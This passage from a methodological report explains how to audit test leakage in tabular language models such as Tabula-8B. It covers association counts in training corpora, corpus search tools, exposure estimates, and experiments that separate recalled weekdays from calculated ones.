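In an invented corpus of 10,000,000 table rows, 1,000 contain the date, 100,000 contain "Tuesday" and 640 contain both. If the two were unrelated, you would expect 1,000 × 100,000 / 10,000,000 = 10 rows to contain both. The actual count is 64 times that, so the PMI is log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

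However, a high PMI can also arise when the corpus does not link the date to the right day, because tables that contain dates tend to contain weekdays as well. Suppose the same rows belong to 100,000 tables, and an auditor counts tables instead of rows. The date appears in 50 tables, and each weekday appears in 2,000.

| Invented counts | Expected by chance | Found | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows with the date and "Tuesday" | 10 | 640 | 6 bits |
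| Rows with the date and "Wednesday" | 10 | 5 | −1 bit |
| Tables with the date and "Tuesday" | 1 | 32 | 5 bits |
| Tables with the date and "Wednesday" | 1 | 32 | 5 bits |

The date often appears in the same row as Tuesday but hardly ever in the same row as Wednesday. It appears in the same table as either day equally often, because a log that covers a few weeks includes every day of the week. An auditor who counted co-occurrences by table and checked only the right answer would report a strong association of 5 bits but have no evidence that the corpus states the fact.

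Leakage shows up when you compare how often the corpus pairs a key, such as a date, with the right answer and with each wrong answer. When the possible answers are about equally common in the corpus, as weekdays roughly are, you can compare the raw counts. For example, if 640 rows pair a date with Tuesday and 5 rows pair it with each of the other six days, Tuesday accounts for 640 of the 670 rows, or 96%. When some answers are much more common than others, pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for their overall frequency. PMI is unreliable for rare pairs, however, because a key that occurs only once in the corpus, next to the right answer, gets a very high score.

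Gorla and Puduppully report no wrong-answer control. They also don't report how many T4 records contain the date, so nobody can calculate the PMI from their results. The association is probably real, because they searched for both values within a record, and the example they print has the weekday in its own column. Still, the count of 844 would be much stronger evidence if they had also reported counts for the six wrong weekdays.

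### Tools for searching open corpora

If the developers have published the corpus, someone may already have built an index of it, which makes a search take seconds or less instead of days. The two basic operations are counting how often a string occurs and retrieving the documents that contain it.

Infini-gram is the most useful of these services for an association search, because it can count the places where two phrases occur near each other. Its documentation page, *API Endpoint*, says that a query of the form "A AND B" counts places where the two are at most 100 tokens apart, and that users can raise this limit to 1,000. A related service, infini-gram mini, covers more text but accepts only one string at a time, according to its own *API Endpoint* page.

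*What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) presents WIMBD, a set of tools, and uses it to compare ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. Outsiders can request individual access to search four of them through the project's *Corpora* page, which excludes the Pile and the image-caption collection LAION for legal reasons.

| Tool | What it can search | Can it count a key and an answer together? |
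|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | Training data of several OLMo models (up to 4.6 trillion tokens), DCLM-baseline, Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile, C4 | Yes, within 1,000 tokens |
| infini-gram mini | Seven Common Crawl web snapshots from January to July 2025, DCLM-baseline, the Pile | Only as one continuous string |
| WIMBD | C4, OpenWebText, RedPajama, Dolma | Through a search engine, on request |
| OLMoTrace | Training data of Olmo models | No, it starts from a model's output |

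The list for infini-gram dates from June 2026 and the one for WIMBD from April 2025. None of the indexes includes T4.

Infini-gram can miss documents that contain both a weekday and a date, because weekday names are so common. If either phrase occurs more than 50,000 times, the service examines a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it and estimates the total. According to the documentation, this can produce a count of zero for pairs of common words. In an invented example, 100 million documents contain "Tuesday" and 844 of these also contain the date. The service would examine one in 2,000 of the "Tuesday" documents and find 0.4 matches on average, so about two searches in three would find none. Users can raise the limit to 500,000, which in this example would give about four matches.

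It is better not to search for the common word as a separate term. Counts of a single string are exact, so an auditor can count "Tuesday, November 30, 2021" and then count the same string with each of the other six weekdays as a control. Infini-gram can also report which tokens follow a given string and how often. A query for "2021-11-30," would show how often each weekday comes next in comma-separated files. If the queried string occurs more than 1,000 times, this result is also an estimate. Infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a query for the letter "a" finds only the word "a".

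An auditor can search for the date with infini-gram mini, retrieve up to 10,000 characters on either side of each match, and count the weekdays in that text with a short program. The searches are case-sensitive, so "TUESDAY" needs a separate query.

OLMoTrace works in the other direction. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, a thesis by its main developer, who also worked on infini-gram, describes it as a system that finds long word-for-word matches between a model's output and the full training data. The software developer Simon Willison showed it running alongside Olmo 3 in November 2025. It is helpful when you want to know where a phrase in a model's paragraph came from. But the answer to a Peloton question is one word, and searching several trillion tokens for "Tuesday" will not show which document taught the model the answer.

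All these tools match strings, so they can miss mentions of a person or place with several names. Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used a program that links names in text to entries in a database. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the main entity in the question and the answer. They wanted to see whether models answer more accurately when there are more such documents, not whether the training data contains the fact. For an auditor, the method handles aliases, but it also counts whole tables and other long documents that can mention two people without saying how they are connected. Counting the documents that mention the main entity with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another city for a question about a birthplace, would show how serious this problem is.

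Coverage remains the main limitation, because an index is no help if it doesn't contain the data the model learned from. The Common Crawl snapshots from 2025 can show that a fact was widely available on the web that year, but Llama 3-8B, the model behind Tabula-8B, came out in 2024. An auditor who uses one corpus as a stand-in for another should say so, and should choose a corpus collected before the model's training ended.

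For T4 itself, auditors have to write their own search. The corpus is about 2 terabytes when compressed, and is available on Hugging Face to anyone who first gets permission to use TabLib, the larger collection from which Gardner and colleagues selected the tables. Gorla and Puduppully describe T4 as about 150 archives containing millions of files, and write that they could not feasibly search it exhaustively. That is understandable for fuzzy matching of every test row against every training row. An association search takes much less computation, because a program can read the corpus once with a list of all the dates in the test and note every weekday that appears in the same row as one of them. Gardner and colleagues filtered all 70 terabytes of TabLib in about four hours on a cluster of ordinary processors, so a single pass through T4 should be practical for a university group. It would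 produce the right-answer counts, the wrong-answer counts and the number of separate tables for every test item.

### From matches to training exposures

T4 contains 844 matching records for one date, but Tabula-8B did not necessarily learn from all of them. The expected number of training exposures is

*E* = Σₜ *m*ₜ · *s*ₜ · *q*ₜ

where *m*ₜ is the number of matching records in table *t*, *s*ₜ is the probability that training included them, and *q*ₜ is the probability that the model then had to produce the answer and did not merely read it. For an ordinary language model that learns to predict every word in its corpus, *q* is close to 1, and *s* can be greater than 1 if the developers repeat a source (it is then the average number of readings). For Tabula-8B both are well below 1.

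Gardner and colleagues report that the model saw about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens, and each table at most once. If *s* is 8% for every record, training included about 844 × 0.08 = 68 of the records. Gardner and colleagues say that training on only part of T4 may be one reason they found no clear relation between the number of suspected copies of a dataset in T4 and the model's accuracy on it.

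The value of *q* depends on how they chose the column the model should predict, which an appendix to their paper explains. For each table, a program discarded columns stored as dates or times, columns without a proper name, text columns in which every value was different, and columns with very long entries. It then picked one of the remaining columns at random as the target. None of these rules excludes a column of weekday names. If a table had both categorical and numeric candidates, the program picked a categorical one with probability 0.9. In such a table, a weekday column that is one of *k* categorical candidates therefore has a probability of 0.9/*k* of being the target.

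Suppose that each matching table has three such candidates, for example the weekday, the location and the type of incident. Then *q* is 0.3, and the weekday was the target column in about 20 of the 68 records. In the other 48, the date and the weekday were both inputs. Training corrected the model only for errors in the target column, so these 48 records gave it no direct practice in producing "Tuesday" from the date.

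The program also removed any column with the same value in every row, so a log of a single day would have lost its weekday column before training, even though the raw table in TabLib contained the fact hundreds of times. An auditor should therefore count occurrences in the filtered corpus.

### Why the average is unreliable

The figure of 68 is an average over all the ways training could have selected the tables, and the actual number may be far from it. Of the 844 matches, 637 come from power-grid monitoring records in a single chunk of T4. Gardner and colleagues capped tables at 1,000 rows, so all 637 could belong to one table. If they do, and training used whole tables, there was an 8% chance that the model was trained on all 637 and a 92% chance that it was trained on none.

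The remaining 207 records contribute about 17 to the average and the power-grid records contribute 51. Because the power-grid records are in one block, the most likely outcome is around 17 records, and the less likely one is more than 600. The standard deviation is about 173, more than twice the average. It would be about 8 if all 844 records had been selected independently.

The choice of target is also all-or-nothing, because the program chose one column for each table. The number of tables is therefore more informative than the number of records. Gorla and Puduppully don't report it, but the matches are spread over 24 chunks, so there must be at least 24 tables. If each table had an 8% chance of being included and a 30% chance of having the weekday as its target, it had a 2.4% chance of teaching the association. With exactly 24 tables, the probability that none of them did is 0.976²⁴,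 or 56%. With 100 tables, it would be 9%. On these assumptions, it is quite possible that training on T4 never required Tabula-8B to predict which weekday 30 November 2021 was.

Even the 8% is uncertain. Gardner and colleagues also report that training took 40,000 steps of roughly 600 rows each, which is about 24 million rows, or 1.1% of the 2.1 billion in T4.

| Assumption | Matching records seen | With the weekday as the target (*q* = 0.3) |
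|---|---|---|
| 8% of T4, by tokens | 68 | 20 |
| 8%, but no power-grid records | 17 | 5 |
| 1.1% of T4, by rows | 10 | 3 |

The two percentages differ because the figures imply about 330 tokens per row in training but 48 per row in the corpus. This is probably because the corpus total counts the tables in a more compact form, whereas a training row repeats every column name and lists the possible answers twice. If so, the lower percentage is better for counting records. It is less clear what it implies for clustering. The model may have seen a few rows from each of many tables, in which case it need not have seen either all of the power-grid records or none of them.

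Repeated records in one table also do less to teach the model a fact than their number suggests. Gardner and colleagues trained the model on groups of rows and let it see earlier rows from the same table, with their answers, when predicting the next one, so that it would learn to use examples in the prompt. If an earlier row in the group already showed that 30 November was a Tuesday, the model could copy the answer instead of remembering it. The groups contained about 25 rows on average, so 637 consecutive power-grid records would have filled only about 26 groups, with one row in each that required knowing the date's weekday.

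All of this concerns only T4. Before its training on tables began, Llama 3-8B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens that its developers have not disclosed. A low estimate for T4 therefore weakens the claim that the model learned this fact from T4, but does not show that it had never learned the fact.

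## Testing whether the model recalls the weekday or calculates it

A model may calculate a date's weekday even when its training data contains the answer. To tell whether the model is recalling or calculating, an auditor needs to know the steps in calculating a weekday, because the two methods fail on different dates.

### What the calculation takes

The best-known method is Zeller's rule, which the German clergyman Christian Zeller published in the 1880s. For any date in the Gregorian calendar, the one in general use today,

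*h* = (*q* + ⌊13(*m* + 1)/5⌋ + *K* + ⌊*K*/4⌋ + ⌊*J*/4⌋ + 5*J*) mod 7

Here *q* is the day of the month, *m* is the month, *J* is the first two digits of the year and *K* is the last two. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod 7" means taking the remainder after division by 7. A result of 0 means Saturday, 1 means Sunday, and so on up to 6 for Friday. January and February count as months 13 and 14 of the previous year, which puts the leap day at the end of the year.

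For 30 November 2021, *q* = 30, *m* = 11, *J* = 20 and *K* = 21:

| Term | Value | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | 30 | The day of the month |
| ⌊13 × 12/5⌋ | 31 | Months of different lengths |
| *K* | 21 | One weekday forward each year |
| ⌊21/4⌋ | 5 | One more for each leap year |
| ⌊20/4⌋ | 5 | One more for every fourth century |
| 5 × 20 | 100 | Five weekdays forward each century |

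The total is 192. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, which is Tuesday.

The month term works because any five consecutive months without February have 153 days, 13 more than 20 weeks. The weekday therefore advances by an average of 13/5 days per month, and the rounding accounts for the difference between long and short months. Iversen (2025) describes a newer method in *Using Simple Linear Models with Truncation* that also replaces the table of month lengths with rounded straight-line formulas. It counts the days since the Gregorian calendar began on Friday, 15 October 1582, and takes the remainder after division by 7.

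Most people would combine recall with calculation by starting from a weekday they remember, such as that of 1 January 2021. Every method has several steps, and an off-by-one error in any of them gives the wrong day. A model that can write before answering can do the steps one at a time, while one that must reply with the weekday alone has to complete them all internally.

### Why a correct answer fits both routes

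Training makes the right next word more probable, regardless of how the model arrives at it. If "30 November 2021" often appears beside "Tuesday" in the training data, and the model has also learned some calendar arithmetic, it can use both the memorised pairing and the arithmetic. Each raises the score the model gives "Tuesday", and the highest-scoring word becomes the answer. The output is the same whether one or both contributed.

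The model may also do something between recalling and calculating. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models do short sums, mainly Llama 3-8B, from which Tabula-8B was made. For 226 − 68, one of its neurons raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180, and other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers. Together, the neurons give 158 the highest score, though no single neuron produces it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor store the sums.

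A model could find weekdays in a similar way. It might have learned that 2021 began on a Friday, that November starts three weekdays later than January in an ordinary year, and that the 30th falls one weekday after the 1st. Together these facts make 30 November 2021 a Tuesday. Covering a century this way requires memorising 100 starting weekdays and a short table of months, instead of about 36,500 pairs of dates and weekdays. That makes a mix of recall and calculation plausible, but it is a conjecture.

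### What each route predicts

| Change to the test | If the model recalls | If the model calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Dates that few documents mention | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Dates centuries away | Accuracy falls to about 14%, or one in seven | Little change |
| Unusual date formats | Accuracy falls if the corpus rarely uses the format | Little change once the model has read the date correctly |
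| An invented calendar, one weekday later than ours | The model gives the real weekday | The model gives the shifted weekday |
| Looking at the errors | They fall mostly on rarely mentioned dates | They cluster where a step is easy to get wrong |

A test of rare dates should compare them with common dates from the same year, so that the arithmetic is equally hard for both. If a model does worse on dates in 1923 than in 2021, that could be because documents mention 1923 less often or because the model handles the number less well.

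A date 400 years later makes a good control, because the calendar repeats every 400 years, or exactly 20,871 weeks. 30 November 2421 will therefore be a Tuesday, like 30 November 2021. In Zeller's rule only the two century terms change, from 5 and 100 to 6 and 120, and the new total of 213 still leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The calculation is almost identical, but hardly any document mentions the later date. Future dates are safer than past ones, because Britain and its colonies used the Julian calendar until 1752 and historical records can disagree about the weekday.

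Testing a model with unusual formats gives weaker evidence. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces *CivilTime-Bench*, a benchmark of clock and calendar problems, such as adding a minute just before the clocks go forward. The researchers trained open models on 60,011 computer-generated examples. The models then scored 74.6% to 86.6% on new examples from the same generator, but those with valid results on both tests lost 36 to 47 points on 500 problems with more natural wording. Since the first test used new examples, the models had learned more than a list of answers. A model can likewise lose accuracy on an unfamiliar format even if it hasn't simply memorised the answers.

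The shifted calendar has a different flaw, because a model can recall "Tuesday" and add one day. It is better to change the lengths of the months, so that the difference from the real calendar varies and no constant correction to a recalled weekday will work. For example, if every month has 30 days and 1 January 2021 is still a Friday, then 30 November comes 329 days later, which is exactly 47 weeks, so it is also a Friday.

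Errors are most useful when they match a particular slip in calculation. Zeller's rule counts January and February as part of the previous year, which is easy to forget. 15 January 2021 was a Friday, but using 21 for *K* instead of 20 gives Saturday. In leap years the same slip puts the answer two days out, so 15 January 2024, a Monday, comes out as Wednesday. The other ten months are unaffected. Recall would not explain why a model did worse in exactly those two months. A model that counts back from today and wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year would be one day out for every date before March 1900.

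### A test design

The following design uses five sets of 200 questions. The first set should come from the years the original test covers, with at least 50 dates in January and February and at least one leap year.

| Set | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar dates | 30 November 2021 | Tuesday |
| The same dates 400 years later | 30 November 2421 | Tuesday |
| The later dates with a starting point | 30 November 2421, given that 1 January 2421 is a Friday | Tuesday |
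| Day numbers | Day 334 of 2021 | Tuesday |
| Thirty-day months | 30 November 2021 in the invented calendar | Friday |

The day numbers make recall harder and calculation easier, since the model only has to count 333 days from New Year's Day. In the last set, the auditor should use only dates on which the two calendars differ, which rules out January, April and May in 2021.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each set needs about

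*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions. Detecting a fall from 99% to 93% takes 164, so 200 is enough. A fall to 50% would show up with about ten. Each date in 2421 has a partner in 2021, so the auditor can also use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the model got exactly one date right. If there are six such pairs and the familiar date is the right one in all six, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is about 3%.

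Analysing error patterns can take far more questions. If wrong answers were random, a third of them would be one day out, because two of the six wrong weekdays are neighbours of the right one. Distinguishing a rate of one-third from two-thirds takes about 16 errors. At the 99.4% accuracy that Tabula-8B reached on the Peloton workouts, collecting 16 errors would take about 2,700 dates. Fewer errors are needed to detect a specific mistake, such as one that affects only dates in January and February. Those months make up 16% of the year, so if the dates are evenly spread, three errors would all fall there by chance only 0.4% of the time.

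If accuracy on the 2421 dates stays near its level for 2021, the model is probably not recalling individual dates. If it drops to about 14% but recovers when the prompt supplies the starting weekday, the model can calculate within a year and lacked only that weekday. The auditor can then check whether it also works this way on familiar years by comparing its accuracy on often-mentioned and seldom-mentioned dates in one such year. Equal accuracy would suggest that the model recalls the starting weekday and calculates from it, while higher accuracy on the often-mentioned dates would suggest that it recalls dates separately. If accuracy on the 2421 dates stays low even with the starting weekday supplied, recall is the best explanation of the original score.

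A model that succeeds with thirty-day months can calculate weekdays, although it may still have recalled the answers in the original test. Before treating failure as evidence of recall, the auditor should check that the model understood the rules, for example by asking how many days February has in the invented calendar.

The auditor should run every set twice, once allowing the model to output only the weekday and once allowing it to write out steps, because the model may use a different method in each case.

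### Direct evidence on the weekdays of dates

The most direct evidence comes from a control experiment in a study of the traditional Chinese calendar, *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*. Han and Liu (2026) asked eleven open models for the weekdays of 100 dates and for each date's place in the sexagenary cycle, which gives every day one of 60 names in a fixed rotation. Both questions require counting days from a known date, but ordinary text states weekdays far more often than sexagenary names.

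| Model | Weekday, answering directly | Weekday, with reasoning | Sexagenary day, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34% | 62% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 75% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 83% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 93% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84% | 97% | 4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73% | not usable | 3% |

The majority-class baseline was 21%. In direct mode, the models produced only 7 to 12 tokens, enough for the answer and its formatting. Among models with at least 4 billion parameters, 62% to 96% of the wrong weekdays were off by one day. Han and Liu interpret the short answers and one-day errors as signs of recall.

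The near misses are weak evidence of whether the models recalled or calculated the weekday, since they were at least as common among wrong answers when the models reasoned. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers were one day out 86% of the time with reasoning and 67% without it. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 88% and 82%. Both a slip in calculation and a confused memory of neighbouring dates can put the answer one day out. Short answers don't show that a model recalled the weekday, because models can do some arithmetic without writing anything.

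The contrast with the sexagenary cycle is more convincing. A model that could silently count the days to a date should be able to use the count for either cycle, yet none of the eleven models got more than 4% of the sexagenary days right. The models could still be using a shortcut that works only for weeks, since a cycle of 7 is easier than a cycle of 60, as Han and Liu acknowledge. Han and Liu do not report accuracy by year or by how often each date appears in text, which would help distinguish recall from such a shortcut.

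One prompt supplied a known weekday as a starting point, but it also contained a long reference table for the Chinese calendar. With this prompt, Qwen3-4B improved from 34% to 51% in direct mode, which suggests that it could do part of the calculation. Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 49% with reasoning, partly because 13 of its 100 answers ran out of space. Auditors using this test should therefore supply the starting weekday in a short prompt without the table.

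### Adding days to a named weekday

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked inside models to see how they handle an easier problem, such as finding the day two days after Monday. They tested all 49 combinations of a weekday and a number from one to seven. Llama 3-8B got 29 right and Mistral 7B got 31. Inside both models, the vectors for the seven weekdays lay in order around a circle. When the researchers moved the point for the starting day to another day's position on the circle, the answer tended to change accordingly, so the circle is part of how the models reach the answer. In the early layers, moving the point worked almost as well as replacing the layer's entire contents.

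In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days by ordinary addition rather than by turning the circle. The model was right 92% of the time when adding up to seven days. They also studied months and hours. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result from a months question into a plain sum, it tended to answer 14. Weekdays gave similar results, and the same 28 neurons did the adding in every task.

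The two findings are compatible, because Feucht and colleagues also found the circle where the model reads the starting day, but not where it adds. In a related study of three models, *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) could redirect the answer by altering the inputs in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, or the prediction in the last third.

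All three studies show models calculating something about weekdays without writing out steps. However, their questions name the starting day, and the model only has to add two small numbers. To find the weekday of a date, a model must first work out a starting point from the day, month and year, which none of these experiments tested. The same methods could test this. If changing the model's internal representation of "30" to "29" changed its answer from Tuesday to Monday as reliably for rarely mentioned dates as for common ones, that would be good evidence of calculation.

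Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3-8B got only 59% of these simple additions right. Tabula-8B was built from that model, so it is unlikely to have reached 99.4% on the Peloton dates by calculating each weekday without writing out the steps. The comparison is imperfect because the additions came without worked examples, Tabula-8B had further training, and the later Llama did much better on the same kind of question. Even so, the comparison favours recall, or the mixed route, over a full calculation.

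### Frequency in the training data

If a model recalls facts, it should do better on those it has read more often. Two studies from 2022 found this pattern. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi and colleagues gave sums and unit conversions to models trained on the Pile, a public corpus. In some cases accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Kandpal and colleagues tested trivia questions on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from about 25% to over 55% as the number of relevant documents in its training data rose from ten to ten thousand.

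*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang et al., 2024) defines distributional memorization as a correlation between the probabilities a model gives to its outputs and the frequencies in its training data. The correlation was strongest for factual questions and weaker for translation and reasoning. A weekday question could be either a factual question or a reasoning one, so it needs its own test.

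These models are now several generations old, but newer work has found similar links for calendars. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the Japanese calendar, which numbers years from the start of each emperor's era. In one task, the models had to find the date ten years after a given date, always across a change of era. The models trained mainly on English scored close to zero even on recent eras. A Japanese model, llm-jp-3-13b, reached 99% on the latest change of era and 82% on the one before. Its training data is public, and its accuracy rose with how often that data mentioned years of the later era (a correlation of 0.996).

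That correlation rests on only four changes of era, and anything else that differs between older and newer eras could produce it. The errors are more informative. Asked for the date ten years after one in Heisei 27, a model may answer Heisei 37, although that era ended in its 31st year and the right answer is Reiwa 7. The model has added correctly but has not accounted for the change of era. So a frequency effect can come from remembering one fact used in a calculation, and does not show that the model recalls the whole answer.

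Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, found little sign of a general skill. They gave six models extra training on either time calculations or questions about the order of events. Scores rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the dataset used for training, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on another dataset of the same kind. They conclude that scores on existing tests of reasoning about time depend largely on knowledge. However, this knowledge includes general conventions such as the lengths of months, which a model also needs to calculate an answer. All six models had 12 billion parameters or fewer and worked without a separate reasoning mode.

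### Changing the rules

The thirty-day calendar is the same type of test that Wu and colleagues (2023) used in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took 11 familiar tasks and changed an assumption in each, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. GPT-4 and the other models often still did better than chance, but consistently worse than under the usual rules. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models understood each change.

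Worse performance under changed rules does not prove that a model had memorised the original answers. People who add well in base 10 are slow in base 9 because they have only practised in base 10. The drop shows that the skill is narrow, but memorisation is only one possible reason. The thirty-day calendar partly avoids this problem because its arithmetic is simpler than the real calendar's. A model that can calculate real weekdays should also manage the simpler version, so if it passes a check that it understands the rules and still fails, that is stronger evidence that it was recalling the real weekdays. Invented rules and data can also replace a leaky test.

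### Models that reason or run code

The models that Wu and colleagues tested are a poor guide to current ones, which can write out long calculations before answering. A named method, such as Zeller's rule, appeared in 90% to 99% of the reasoning that Han and Liu examined for weekday questions. The weekdays of other dates also appeared in the reasoning, and 63% to 90% of these were correct, depending on the model. The models therefore combined remembered weekdays with arithmetic even when they wrote out the steps.

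A model's written steps do not always reflect how it reaches its answer, but its errors can show whether it used them. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next got a sexagenary day wrong, 67% of its answers were exactly what it would get by counting correctly from a wrong starting point in its own reasoning, compared with 3% expected by chance. For Qwen3.6, the figure was 39%, compared with 6% by chance. In these cases, the models were very probably using the steps they wrote.

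The clearest evidence of calculation comes from three of Anthropic's models. Without tools and at low reasoning effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 71% of the sexagenary days right, Sonnet 5.5 got 96% and Opus 5.5 got 98%. Their typical answer lengths ranged from 308 to 1,010 tokens. Han and Liu did not test these models on the weekday questions, but a model that can count days in a 60-day cycle can also do so in a 7-day cycle.

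An auditor can test calculation separately from recall of stored weekdays by using date calculations that nobody is likely to have written down. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts with questions such as the date 10 years and 1 month after February 1068. To make the questions harder in stages, the researchers add days, express the interval entirely in days (for example, 3,674 days after 26 February 1068), and then double and triple it.

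A model that can run code can use a program to do the calendar arithmetic. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a test environment with a function that returns the weekday of any date, and rates working out the weekday as hard without such a function. *SPAN* (2025), a benchmark for converting dates between calendars, also uses date functions in code.

When Han and Liu put the computed weekday in the prompt, all eleven open models copied it correctly every time, including one that scored only 9% without it. A model with no calendar ability can therefore get a perfect score if it has a tool that computes the weekday. But a model with such a tool may still answer from memory, so the auditor has to check the log for each question to see whether the model called the tool and with which date.

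## Testing a model whose training data is not public

An association search needs the training corpus, and most developers do not publish theirs. *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data* (Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen, 2025) tested 15 models, of which only two, GPT-J and T0, had public training data. For the rest, an auditor can only send prompts and study the answers.

When the training data is not public, an auditor cannot use prompts to determine where a model learned a fact. Prompts can show at most that the model knows the fact and needs nothing else to answer the question.

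### Deleting inputs

By this point the auditor has screened the columns and found a suspected key, such as the workout date. The auditor then runs the same test items three times: with the full row, with only the key, and with everything except the key. In each run, the auditor must delete the same columns from the example rows in the prompt so that they match the row being tested.

| Accuracy with the key alone | Accuracy with everything except the key | Likely explanation |
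|---|---|---|
| High | Near the baseline | The key settles the answer |
| High | High | There is a second route, such as an instructor who teaches only on Tuesdays |
| Near the baseline | High | The other columns settle the answer |
| Near the baseline | Near the baseline, although the full row scores high | The model combines columns, or the key is incomplete |

Gorla and Puduppully report no such test of Tabula-8B, but running one on the Peloton workouts would probably give the pattern in the top row. That would confirm that the model needs only the date. The auditor would still need the tests with rare dates and an invented calendar to tell recall from calculation.

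The key alone gives much stronger evidence in the Bitcoin test, because nobody can calculate a price from a date. The prompt would have to name Bitcoin, since a date does not identify an asset. It should also ask for the price in dollars instead of the quartile, because Bitcoin cost far less in 2015 than in 2021 and a model that knew only the general trend could often pick the right quartile. If the model gives prices accurate to within a percent, it is recalling them, but the auditor cannot tell whether it learned them from a copy of the test or from an unrelated page.

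Deleting columns can also lower accuracy just because a row with one column differs from the many-column rows the model was trained on. To avoid this, the auditor can instead fill the other columns with values from randomly chosen rows. The auditor can also change only the date in the original row. If the answer changes to the new date's weekday, the model is using the date.

Researchers who work with images have used deletion on a much larger scale. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DatBench*, took questions from 33 datasets and put them to 27 vision-language models, which accept both images and text, but left out the images. On VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs, at least one model gave the right answer to over 70% of the questions. (Gorla and Puduppully cite this as up to 70% of benchmarks, but it is a share of the questions within one.)

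A typical model's accuracy without the image was lower than 70%, because a question counted if any one of the 27 models answered it correctly. This measure would be useless for questions whose answer is a day of the week, because if 27 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 1 − (6/7)²⁷, or 98%, of the questions. For datasets with multiple-choice questions or other answers that are easy to guess, Joshi and colleagues required more models to succeed, up to eight. In total they removed 54% of the questions.

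A better test is to compare accuracy with and without the input, as Joshi and colleagues also did. Removing the image lowered the models' accuracy by 60.2 points on counting objects but only 14.9 on spatial reasoning. The researchers take the smaller drop as a sign that models answer spatial questions largely from the text. But even the best model got only 36.8% of the cleaned-up spatial questions right with the images, so there was little accuracy to lose. The comparison works best when the score on the full input is high, as it was for Peloton.

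Joshi and colleagues give three reasons why a model can answer a question about an image without seeing the image. The question may ask for a general fact, such as the number of stages in a mosquito's development. It may have an obvious best guess, such as the colour of a toilet. Or it may contain all the information needed, such as how often the digit 2 occurs in the numbers from 1 to 30. Only the mosquito question resembles task leakage. A model given only the key from a table could score highly for any of these reasons, so the auditor has to rule out guessing and calculation before calling the result recall.

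### Renaming and scrambling

If a model has memorised a table, changing the table's appearance should make the memory harder to use. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using five well-known tables that the models had at least partly memorised and five that seemed new to them. They first presented each table in its original form, then slightly altered some digits and disguised names and identifiers. Next they reworded the table, for example changing "BMI" to "Body mass index". Finally they replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on, turned categories into codes and rescaled the numbers.

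| GPT-4's accuracy | Original | Reworded | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (memorised) | 96% | 80% | 65% |
| Wine (memorised) | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| Iris (memorised) | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| ACS Income (new) | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| ACS Travel (new) | 62% | 65% | 48% |

Between the original and reworded versions, GPT-4 lost an average of about 6 points on the five memorised tables, while GPT-3.5 lost 3. Neither changed much on the new tables. Half of GPT-4's loss came from Titanic, a list of the ship's passengers used to test whether the model can predict who survived. Most of that fall, from 96% to 82%, had already happened when the researchers disguised the names and identifiers and altered some digits. GPT-4 had probably been recognising individual passengers, and these changes removed most of the details it could recognise them by.

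The right-hand column shows why a drop in score may not come from losing access to memorised data. GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorised ACS Income, a table of American census data, yet it lost 21 points when the variable names were removed. A person would do worse too, because they could guess that a 50-year-old with a doctorate who works 60 hours a week earns a lot, but could guess nothing about income from "X1 = 0.8".

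The same problem affects a more formal test in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* by Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025, later revised). They hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and asked the model to choose each missing value from five options, so guessing would score 20%. They used eight public tables and a synthetic one that no model could have seen. They repeated the questions on three altered versions of each table. In one they drew each column's values independently at random, in another they consistently swapped values within each column, and in the third they replaced names and categories with codes.

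| Share of questions right | Real table | Columns drawn at random | Values swapped | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Qwen-32B | 71% | 55% | 20% | 12% |
| Credit, Qwen-32B | 81% | 37% | 23% | 53% |
| Diabetes, Llama-70B | 18% | 18% | 14% | 42% |
| Synthetic, Llama-70B | 18% | 20% | 17% | 13% |

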